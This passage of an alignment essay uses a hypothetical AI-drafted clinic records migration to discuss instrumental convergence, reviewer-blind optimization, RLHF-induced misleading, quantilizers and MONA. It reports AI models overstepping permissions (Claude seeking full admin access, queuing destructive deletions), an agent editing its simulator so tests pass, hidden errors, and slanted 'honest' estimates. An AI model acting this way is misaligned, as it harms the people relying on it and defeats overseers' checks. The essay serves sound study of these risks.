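These objections are much weaker against the open account, which doesn't require an attempt to control humanity. A proposer could value privacy, respect the law and refuse to rob banks, and still keep access when doing so requires no sacrifice. Even a weak preference for keeping access could have a large effect on the clinic's 60 open choices, but a weak habit of tidying up would have just as large an effect in the other direction. We can't tell from the theorems which of these a particular language model has.

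In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives each agent randomly selected desires and works out which choices would be rational for it. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and toward choices that preserve the agent's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering people may not be a way to do that, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The bias against chance may be more relevant to the clinic than any drive for power, because a second copy of the records and an account that still works on Monday both leave less to chance.

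Tarsney thinks the original idea contains some truth. He describes a situation by the *lotteries* an agent could bring about in it, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. One situation offers more power than another if it makes all of the other's lotteries available and adds more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the one that offers more power. If that situation gives the agent added room to adjust the probabilities in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

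Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that even his simplest results have consequences. For example, an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach a more powerful position. He concedes that in real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more, and that an agent usually gains one kind of power and gives up another.

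He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His example works with four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a chance of 1/6 each. The table gives the chance that the agent ends up satisfied:

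| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so neither position is more powerful for agents in general. Similarly, if a proposer had to choose between a second backup that prevents one disaster and an open account that makes one particular success more likely, the manager couldn't use instrumental convergence to predict the choice. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power is attractive for almost any goal unless the risks are high or the agent already expects to do well.

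### Evidence from current models

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether training a model to pursue rewards makes it express more of these subgoals. It used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker rewards correct solutions to problems such as mathematics and coding.

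The researchers gave the model the same 76 test scenarios from InstrumentalEval at 16 points in training. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the relevant kind of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
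| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

After rising, the share fell to less than half its starting level, so more reinforcement learning does not always produce more instrumental reasoning. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after it.

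The exact percentages are uncertain. With only 76 tasks, the 95% confidence interval at the peak runs from about 34% to 58%. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 55% of answers at that point, but on 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for checkable answers may narrow a model's behavior instead of creating open-ended pressure to seek power.

That seems plausible, and it fits the theory. Extra money or access rarely helps a model solve a set math problem, so this training does little to reward acquiring them. Training on long tasks with real accounts and budgets could have a different effect. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about dramatic scenarios, so a model could score zero on it and still leave the clinic's account open.

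Anthropic reports a case from its own work that is much closer to the clinic's. Someone asked Claude, the company's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. Auto mode's automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In a third, Claude tried to shut down processes on a massive scale and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

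All three attempts exceeded Claude's permissions, but only the billing case involved acquiring more access than the task needed. Anthropic chose these examples to show that its check works, and it doesn't say how often such attempts happen. The check stopped all three, whereas the 148 overreaching actions in the user study described earlier went ahead.

None of these reports describes an AI writing extra access into a plan that a person then approved. Such access could be harder to catch, because an automated check might treat the manager's approval of "user accounts" in the clinic's summary as consent to an administrator account.

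The billing case also has a simple explanation. A role with full control works for almost any task, while finding the narrowest role that can read billing data takes some knowledge of the cloud provider's permissions. Engineers in a hurry take the same shortcut. Choosing the broad role for this reason is a mild form of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't require any desire for control.

Making the narrow role just as easy to use could show whether Claude chose the broad one for convenience or because it prefers to have more access. If Claude then picks the narrow role, convenience was probably the reason. If it still picks the broad role, goes to extra trouble to get it, or keeps it after the job is finished, a preference for access becomes more likely. An open account carries much the same risk for the clinic either way, but the remedy is different. If the reason was convenience, a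 ready-made account that expires on Sunday night would largely fix the problem, but if Claude prefers to have access, it could look for it in another of the 400 steps.

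## Costs pushed into what the reviewer does not check

The clinic's plan also deletes the old system's logs. A preference for access can't explain this, because deleting logs gives the AI no new access. A simpler explanation is that the proposer ranks plans by the two things the manager checks, the price and the Monday opening, and storing old logs costs money. Such a proposer has no hidden aim and isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it can still leave the clinic worse off, and optimizing better for what the manager checks can make the result worse.

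### Four attributes and one budget

Suppose the proposer can divide 100 units of effort among four attributes of the move: a low price, a punctual opening, control over who can reach the records, and evidence for any later inquiry into a privacy breach. The value of each attribute to the clinic is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The manager reviews only the price and the opening, and the proposer's score is the value of those two. The table shows what happens as the proposer shifts effort toward them, dividing it equally within the reviewed pair and within the unreviewed pair.

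| Effort on the reviewed pair | Reviewed score | Value of the unreviewed pair | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 19.9 |
| 80 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 90 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The score rises from 10 to 14.1 while the value to the clinic falls from 20 to 14.1. Most of that loss comes from moving the last ten units, which lowers the value by 3.7 and adds only 0.7 to the score. Moving the first ten lowers the value by about 0.1.

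Optimizing the score can increase total value at first, depending on the starting point. If the clinic had begun with only 10 units on the reviewed pair, its total value would have been 17.9, and moving the first 40 units to that pair would have raised it to 20.

The functions in this example come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which applies them to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimize only two of these. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

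In the general model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so eventually more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot increases that objective as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and score higher.

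The severity of the harm depends on two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. When both hold, the robot eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, if the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

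The square-root example limits the loss because an attribute that gets no effort is worth zero at worst. Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms removes that limit. An even split then gives a reviewed score of 6.4 and a total value of 12.9. If each unreviewed attribute gets one unit of effort, the score and the value are both 7.8. If each gets a hundredth of a unit, the score is still about 7.8, but the value is −1.4. The value falls without limit as that effort approaches zero, even though the score can never exceed 7.82. Logarithms suit an attribute whose complete absence would be a disaster, such as access control for patient records.

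Real attributes don't always compete as they do in this model. Checking the transferred records costs money, but it also helps the clinic open on time, so even a proposer that cares only about price and punctuality will do some of it. The attributes most at risk are those that help with neither, such as the logs and the leftover account. Current language models also don't optimize anything this completely, and they may keep logs without being rewarded for it because they learned from people who do.

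Economists have studied the same problem in the design of pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed employees who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Strong bonuses for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can serve the employer better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to translate goals into workable terms and lose much in the process.

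### Adding more attributes to the review

If the manager also reviewed evidence, and the proposer split its effort equally among the three reviewed attributes, the value to the clinic would rise from 14.1 to 17.3. The proposer would still put no effort into control over access.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective would need. They consider an agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold. In a simplified form, their lower bound is

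information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance. *D* is the gap between the safety threshold and what one would get by optimizing an arbitrary objective. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for contingency plans. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must also rank many others correctly.

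Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01, with allowance for its variation. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want, roughly the size of a small photograph. The numbers are much larger in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent, where describing a single outcome could take terabytes and a sufficient contingency plan could list millions or billions of outcomes.

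Their result shows that the requirement can be huge, but not that it is huge for tasks like the clinic's. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. People's values seem much more regular than that, and the text that language models are trained on already contains much information about them. Someone who learns that the clinic wants to keep its access logs can guess that it also wants to keep its prescription history.

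One of their examples is close to the clinic's problem. A coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A manager who looked at the outages and the test results would see a success, although the risk of a severe blackout had gone up. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many tricks to list beforehand.

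### Leaving everything else alone

The manager could ask that anything she hasn't mentioned stay as it is, instead of listing everything she values. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If the unmentioned attributes can't change, any rise in a suitably chosen score is an equal rise in value. In the clinic example, the two unreviewed attributes would keep their 25 units each, and the total would stay at 20.

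It is much harder to tell a planner what "as it is" means without listing the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalize an AI heavily for any difference between the world with it and the world as it would have been without it. But a records migration is supposed to make a big difference. A penalty heavy enough to save the logs might also stop the migration, and a lighter one might allow both the migration and the loss of the logs, because deleting some log files is a small change compared with moving the whole archive. To be useful here, the penalty would have to weight changes by how much they matter to the clinic.

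The manager can do this for a few kinds of change. She could require that the plan delete nothing permanently and leave no new account open after Sunday. These rules are easy to check and would prevent two of the plan's three worrying steps. They wouldn't affect the second copy of the records, because making a copy deletes nothing and the outside provider needs no account at the clinic.

She could also change what she reviews during the work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can reach the best possible outcome if the proposer works on a few attributes at a time and leaves the rest alone. In each round, she picks the attribute where extra effort would help most and the one where it would help least. Suppose price and opening have 40 units each, while access control and evidence have 10 each, for a total value of 19.0. She first asks the proposer to optimize price and evidence together,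 and it gives them 25 units each. She then does the same with opening and access control, which raises the total to 20.

The reviewer never has to review more than two attributes at once, but she must know that all four exist and what state each is in. The method also requires a proposer that changes things slowly enough for her to react, since a migration done over a weekend might delete the logs before the second round.

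A proposer could help by asking questions before it acts. Asking about all 60 open choices would take an hour at a minute each, and the manager would probably start clicking through them, as many users do with permission requests. Three questions, about the account, the logs and the second copy, would take three minutes. A simple rule would be to ask first about choices where a wrong guess would do serious harm and be hard to undo. Permanent deletion would come near the top of that list, and the order of the transfer near the bottom. But the proposer can only ask about effects it has represented, and one that is built to optimize only price and opening has no reason to ask about the logs. The clinic would have to require the questions or reward the proposer for asking good ones.

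### When approval is the goal

The clinic at least cares about price and opening. A proposer could instead rank plans by how likely the manager is to approve them, which depends on how they look to her. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes where a powerful search for approval might lead.

He imagines an evil superintelligence that people have constrained so well that it can only design future worlds for them to inspect. If they approve a world, it becomes real exactly as designed. The AI designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistibly attractive during inspection but contains terrible suffering in places the inspectors don't reach. This is possible because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world.

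Armstrong then considers a case with no AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds could find one that nobody designed. He thinks *marketing worlds* are another danger. These score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector, though they contain no deliberately hidden evil. In a comment on his own post, he compares two superintelligences, one looking after independent, happy people and the other controlling human-like puppets. If an inspector measures signs of happiness, the puppets will do better, because their controller can make each one display whatever the inspector wants to see.

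One objection is that a high score for appearance doesn't by itself make a good outcome less likely. If appearance and real quality are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the best-looking one is, on average, as good as one picked at random. To conclude that it is worse, one has to assume that looking good and being good draw on the same limited resource, such as effort.

In the clinic example, choosing the plan with the highest score can help or hurt, depending on the alternatives. Among plans that use all 100 units well, effort spent on the reviewed pair has to come from somewhere else, so the highest-scoring plan is the worst in the table. But many real plans waste effort. A plan that divides its effort evenly but wastes half of it has a reviewed score of 7.1 and a value of 14.1 to the clinic, the same value as the plan that puts everything into the reviewed pair. The highest-scoring plan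 is better than plans that waste even more. Choosing by score is therefore quite reasonable when plans differ mainly in competence. It becomes more dangerous once all the candidates are competent and the score can rise only by taking effort from something else.

### Settling for a good plan

Armstrong suggests choosing at random among the worlds that inspectors would find acceptable, because siren and marketing worlds should be rare among them. He also suggests searching fewer worlds. For instance, 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, provided none of the decisions brings in another optimizer.

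A small search can be safer than a large one. Suppose one plan in 100 is good and one in a million is bad but looks better than all the good ones. A search through 500 random plans has a 99.3% chance of including a good plan and only about a 0.05% chance of including a bad one that looks better. A search through ten million will almost certainly include one of the bad plans and choose it. The clinic's 60 choices, with four options each, allow about 10³⁶ plans, which is enough for a powerful search to go wrong in this way.

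A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes this idea more precise. It starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those that competent administrators would write for the same job. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. A plan in that top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, and every other plan becomes impossible. So for any hidden cost that is never negative,

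expected hidden cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

Suppose one in 1,000 administrators' plans contains a hidden mistake that costs the clinic $200,000. The expected cost of a randomly chosen administrator's plan is then $200. With *q* at 10%, the expected cost can't exceed $2,000, and with *q* at 1%, it can't exceed $20,000. A proposer that always picks the highest-scoring plan could cost the clinic the full $200,000 every time if that plan contains the mistake.

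Sampling several plans from a language model and keeping the best one gives a similar guarantee. If the clinic samples ten plans, no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If one administrator in 20 deletes the logs to save money, a quantilizer with *q* at 5% might do it every time, because those plans could make up the entire top 5%. The quantilizer protects the clinic well against strange plans that hardly anyone would write, but much less against common bad habits such as leaving an account open.

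Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with the best policies available without any information about the environment or what people want, and receives a penalty for moving away from them. If some of those policies are better than others, any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, is enough for some objective and level of optimization to improve on the starting point. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during training, or stop training early. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level, and keeping the agent close to its starting policies also limits how much good it can do.

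### Honest approval of a bad plan

A more honest proposer wouldn't solve the whole problem. Every line of the summary that the clinic's manager approves is true. Yet if someone had asked her whether the clinic should be able to find out who had opened a patient's file, she would have said yes at once. One can therefore call her decision a mistake by her own standards without claiming to know her values better than she does.

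Some alignment researchers worry that selecting plans for approval will favor plans that benefit from many kinds of reviewer mistakes. Reviewers might not ask about an effect they would immediately recognize as important. They might feel pressure to judge a plan by what is easy to measure or defend in public, or become attached to it and explain away its problems. True statements in the right order can also persuade people of a great deal. This can happen without the AI thinking about manipulation, as long as developers keep the systems whose plans win approval.

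Approval is also less reliable when a plan leaves decisions for later. Line 5 of the clinic's summary, "Check the transferred records for errors", leaves open what happens if the check finds 3,000 of them. A plan might include a sensible-sounding rule for deciding, and the manager could approve it without knowing what it would lead to.

The manager could ask an honest AI whether the plan contains anything she would regret approving. Current models can often give a useful answer, but the AI first has to work out what matters to her. Yudkowsky raised this objection to a similar idea of Karnofsky's. An AI that developers selected for winning approval may be bad at working this out, even if it never says anything false.

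### Training on what reviewers can see

Developers often train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people see only part of what the AI did, their preferences reflect only that part.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this training rewards. For each course of events, they compare its true value with the value that the human expects after seeing only some of it. The human overestimates the AI's work when the expected value is higher than the true one, and underestimates it when it is lower. They define two kinds of failure relative to an AI that does what is truly best:

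- *Deceptive inflation* means that the human overestimates the AI's work more on average, and that the work looks better to her as a result of the AI's overall behavior.
- *Overjustification* means that the human underestimates the AI's work less on average, but that its true value is lower.

An AI overjustifies when it uses too many resources to show that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could describe the past week in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour proving how much work they did.

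They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the training's favorite behavior is not truly the best and the truly best behavior is not the training's favorite. The result assumes that the same events always look the same to the human, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best behavior for its objective. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

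The behavior that training favors has a higher apparent value than the best behavior but a lower true value. The reviewer must therefore overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the best behavior. The first is called deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. If the human sees no message about a package, she might think either that the installation failed and the AI hid the error, or that the AI never tried to install it. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the AI learns during training to hide its errors.

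The clinic's transfer could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a complete transfer is worth 10, a transfer with visible errors is worth 2 because staff can repair some of them, and a transfer with hidden errors is worth 0. The manager believes that a report with no errors means a complete transfer 90% of the time, so she rates a transfer with such a report at its expected value of 9. When a transfer goes wrong, hiding the errors raises her rating from 2 to 9 and lowers the true value from 2 to 0. Hiding them would lower her rating only if she believed that a report with no errors meant a complete transfer less than 20% of the time.

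Correcting for what the human can't see helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behavior. When they gave the learning system exact information about what the simulated human believed after each observation, it found the best behavior in three of them. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden a failure, so the human's choices can't show how much she minds the hiding itself. In practice, developers would also have to estimate what each reviewer believes, which is hard.

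### An experiment and its repair

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked evaluators to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story but had only three minutes. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.

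In a pilot study, people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, so those tests were its reviewed attributes. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after |
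|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

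Many people took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the model saw only a short excerpt from the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. The trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it learned to sound convincing. In their reproduction, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

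Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the stories with general preferences, one of the three cases, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other features of the setup. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions were cut off in roughly a third of cases. They would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

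In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers argued that cutting long inputs is common, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair description of many reviewers, including the clinic manager. But it doesn't explain why the model that answered the questions couldn't read the stories either. A proposer normally knows much more about its plan than the reviewer does, so it can do good work as well as make its work look good. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what proposers learn when both are possible, although the programming result is worth repeating properly.

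Later work reaches similar conclusions on narrower questions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers got the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds of misleading language in the study became more common. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, rose by about 4.1%. Paltering matters particularly for plan summaries because a reviewer can check every line without finding a false one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes conditions under which data about people's preferences can push a model toward uncritical agreement with them.

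### Rewarding each step separately

Training on final results can also teach an AI to act early in ways that earn it good reviews later. Suppose the clinic's AI first designs a check for transfer errors and later reports what the check found. A weak check finds fewer errors, so the report looks better. If training adds up the rewards from both steps, it can encourage the AI to design a weak check.

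MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes this connection. The AI learns from each step only through the reward for that step, so a step gets no credit if it later leads to a good result. To keep the AI from becoming short-sighted, the reviewer judges each step by what she expects it to lead to.

Suppose the manager rates a thorough check 8 and a weak check 3. The later report gets a 2 after the thorough check, because the report shows many errors, and a 9 after the weak one. Ordinary training compares the totals, 10 and 12, and favors the weak check. MONA compares only the 8 and the 3 when it trains the first step, so it favors the thorough check. The manager doesn't need to know that the AI could have used the weak check to improve its report, as long as she can see that the check is weak.

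With MONA, the AI can't learn a strategy whose benefits the reviewer doesn't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent misleading choices within a single step. If the manager rates a check from a one-line description, the AI can still learn to describe weak checks more favorably. If developers train a proposer on one verdict for the entire plan, all 400 steps count as a single step, and MONA gives no protection.

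## Measuring how much of the proposer's preferences the details carry

A developer that rewards only finished plans gives a proposer little reason to drop small preferences that never cost it an approval. The clinic's storage provider could reflect such a preference, or the choice could mean nothing. Three quantities help to separate these cases, and people easily confuse them:

- *Freedom* is the number of refinements that fit the summary.
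- *Goal information* is how much someone would learn about the proposer's objective by reading all the details after the summary.
- *Effect* is how far the details move the outcome for the people the plan is meant to serve.

### Many refinements, few objectives

The clinic's 60 four-way choices allow 4⁶⁰ refinements, a number that is easier to handle in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of four options takes two such answers, so the plan has 120 bits of freedom.

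Research on hierarchical planning, in which a system first plans in broad actions and then fills in the steps, offers a way to describe this freedom. In *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe describe a broad action by the set of states that the system can reach through some choice of steps. They call this semantics "angelic" because the planning agent will eventually make the open choices in its own best interest. For "Clean up the old system and switch it off", the set includes a state where the clinic has an archive of its logs and one where it has none.

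If the planner has the same objective as the user, one good state in the set is enough, because the planner will choose it. The clinic's manager can't count on that, because the proposer chooses the state and may have a different objective. She would be safer asking whether she could accept every state in the set. Listing the set exactly is usually impossible, so Marthi and colleagues use upper and lower approximations. The upper one is more useful to her because it includes every reachable state, and perhaps some unreachable ones. If it contains no state she would refuse, no choice of details can lead to one.

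Freedom limits how much the details could reveal about the objective, but they may reveal much less. Write *G* for the proposer's objective, *S* for the summary and *D* for the details. The goal information is

*I*(*G*; *D* | *S*) = *H*(*G* | *S*) − *H*(*G* | *D*, *S*)

Here *H*(*G* | *S*) is the manager's uncertainty about the objective after reading the summary, and *H*(*G* | *D*, *S*) is her uncertainty after reading the details too. The difference can't be larger than her uncertainty at the start. If she considers eight objectives equally likely, she can learn at most 3 bits about the objective from the details, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight. If all 4⁶⁰ refinements are equally likely to appear, the details contain 120 bits, and at least 117 of them come from something other than the objective, such as the order in which the search tried the options. Two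 of the 60 choices could carry all 3 bits, since two four-way choices have 16 combinations.

Details that carry little information about the proposer's goals can still have a large effect. In the invented cases below, an open account raises the chance of a $500,000 break-in from 1% to 5%, which adds $20,000 to the clinic's expected loss. Selling the patient records costs the clinic $500,000 for certain.

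| Case | Goal information | Cost to the clinic when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight equally likely objectives leads to a different way of naming the archive files | 3 bits | $0 |
| One of two equally likely objectives leaves the account open | 1 bit | $20,000 |
| One proposer in 100 has an objective that makes it sell the records | 0.08 bits | $500,000 |
| Every objective leaves the account open | 0 bits | $20,000 |

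The sale of the records carries so little information on average because the manager would nearly always have guessed the objective correctly without reading the details. In the last case, she learns nothing about the objective from the details because access helps with every possible objective, but the clinic still bears the risk, so measuring goal information can't replace checking for harm. Some safeguards reduce the effect without measuring goal information. A quantilizer, for example, caps how strongly a proposer can select among refinements.

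### When a default is only a default

The swap test is a working definition of goal content, not an established measure. If a proposer tends to choose the same details whatever its objective, the details contain no information about its goals.

One can object that this reads too much into ordinary discretion. Anyone who delegates a job leaves some choices to whoever does it. A builder who always buys from the same timber yard is probably not working for the yard. On this view, an AI system that keeps choosing the same provider has a default rather than a goal.

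There is good evidence that strong defaults can be easy to override. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, to add a feature to a small web application. Each task had two solutions that worked equally well, such as writing an identifier as a number or as text in the program's output. When the code contained no relevant examples, all four agents favored the same solution in each of six such pairs. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

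The location of the examples strongly affected whether the agents followed them. Three examples in files that dealt with the same kind of data led to 96% adoption, while three in files for a related kind of data led to 4%. A written rule that contradicted all the existing code worked in 59 of 60 trials with two of the agents, compared with 38 of 60 for a code example alone. The AI might similarly choose the clinic's storage provider because of a settings file it happened to read, and one written line from the manager might change that choice.

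This makes agreement between proposers seem weaker evidence of a shared aim. However, the agents had instructions to follow the conventions of the existing code, and nobody benefits from an identifier being a number. A preference that benefits someone might be harder to override.

A more telling test changes who benefits. A detail that serves a goal should change with the beneficiary, while a default should stay the same. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Value Leakage* (2026). In one example, they asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule.

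Most of the models gave different estimates depending on the rule, which a default belief about giraffes can't explain. In one case, the good cause would win only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model began at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times and ended at 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was giving an honest estimate.

Some of their other tests are closer to the open choices in a plan. When a user asked for a random pick between two leisure activities, GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the pick as random. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labeled as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled as OpenAI's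 GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small, that they built the tasks for this purpose, and that they didn't test high-stakes work. They also inferred some of the values from the same behavior that the values were supposed to explain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports part of their explanation, since it found that a model favors things associated with itself partly because of which system it thinks it is. Neither study involved a plan like the clinic's, but the random picks show that a choice can reflect a preference even when the request doesn't call for one.

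The objection is still right about blame, since a proposer with a careless default hasn't betrayed anyone. But a bad default harms the clinic as much as a bad goal does. A default in a widely used model can also do more harm than a builder's habit, because the model may pick the same provider for thousands of clinics.

### Nine choices

Suppose the clinic's plan requires choosing an outside company nine times, and provider X is one of four equally good options each time. A neutral proposer picks X one time in four. A proposer partial to X picks it three times in four and otherwise picks equally among the remaining three.

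A pick of X is three times as likely from the partial proposer as from the neutral one, so it triples the odds that the proposer is partial. A pick of any other company divides those odds by three. If the proposer is in fact partial, the average evidence from each choice is

¾ · log₂ 3 − ¼ · log₂ 3 = ½ · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits

Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. At 0.79 bits per choice, that works out to 8.4 choices, so the manager needs about nine.

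No single choice is suspicious, because a competent administrator would approve X each time and the neutral proposer also picks it often. The evidence is in the pattern across the nine choices, so someone who checks only one can't see it.

Nine choices are enough only on average. Seven picks of X out of nine give odds of 243 to 1, but six give only 27 to 1. The partial proposer picks X seven or more times in about 60% of cases, and the neutral one does so in about one case in 745. With 19 choices, the partial proposer's picks would pass 100 to 1 about 92% of the time. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A manager who thought that one proposer in 1,000 was partial should still put the chance at only about 20% after seeing seven picks of X out of nine.

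The calculation depends heavily on what a neutral proposer would do. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the protocol for a planned study, does not use an even split as the baseline for a coding tool's choice of software libraries, because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. If X is the better product, so that a neutral proposer would pick it 60% of the time, each choice by the partial proposer gives only 0.07 bits, and the manager would need about 93 choices.

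A subtler preference is also hard to detect. If a proposer picks X 40% of the time when a neutral one would pick it 25% of the time, the manager needs about 86 choices to detect the preference, and the plan has only 60 open choices. Even if all 60 were choices of company, X would get 24 on average, compared with 15 from the neutral proposer, and the average evidence would be only about 26 to 1.

### Whose products coding assistants choose

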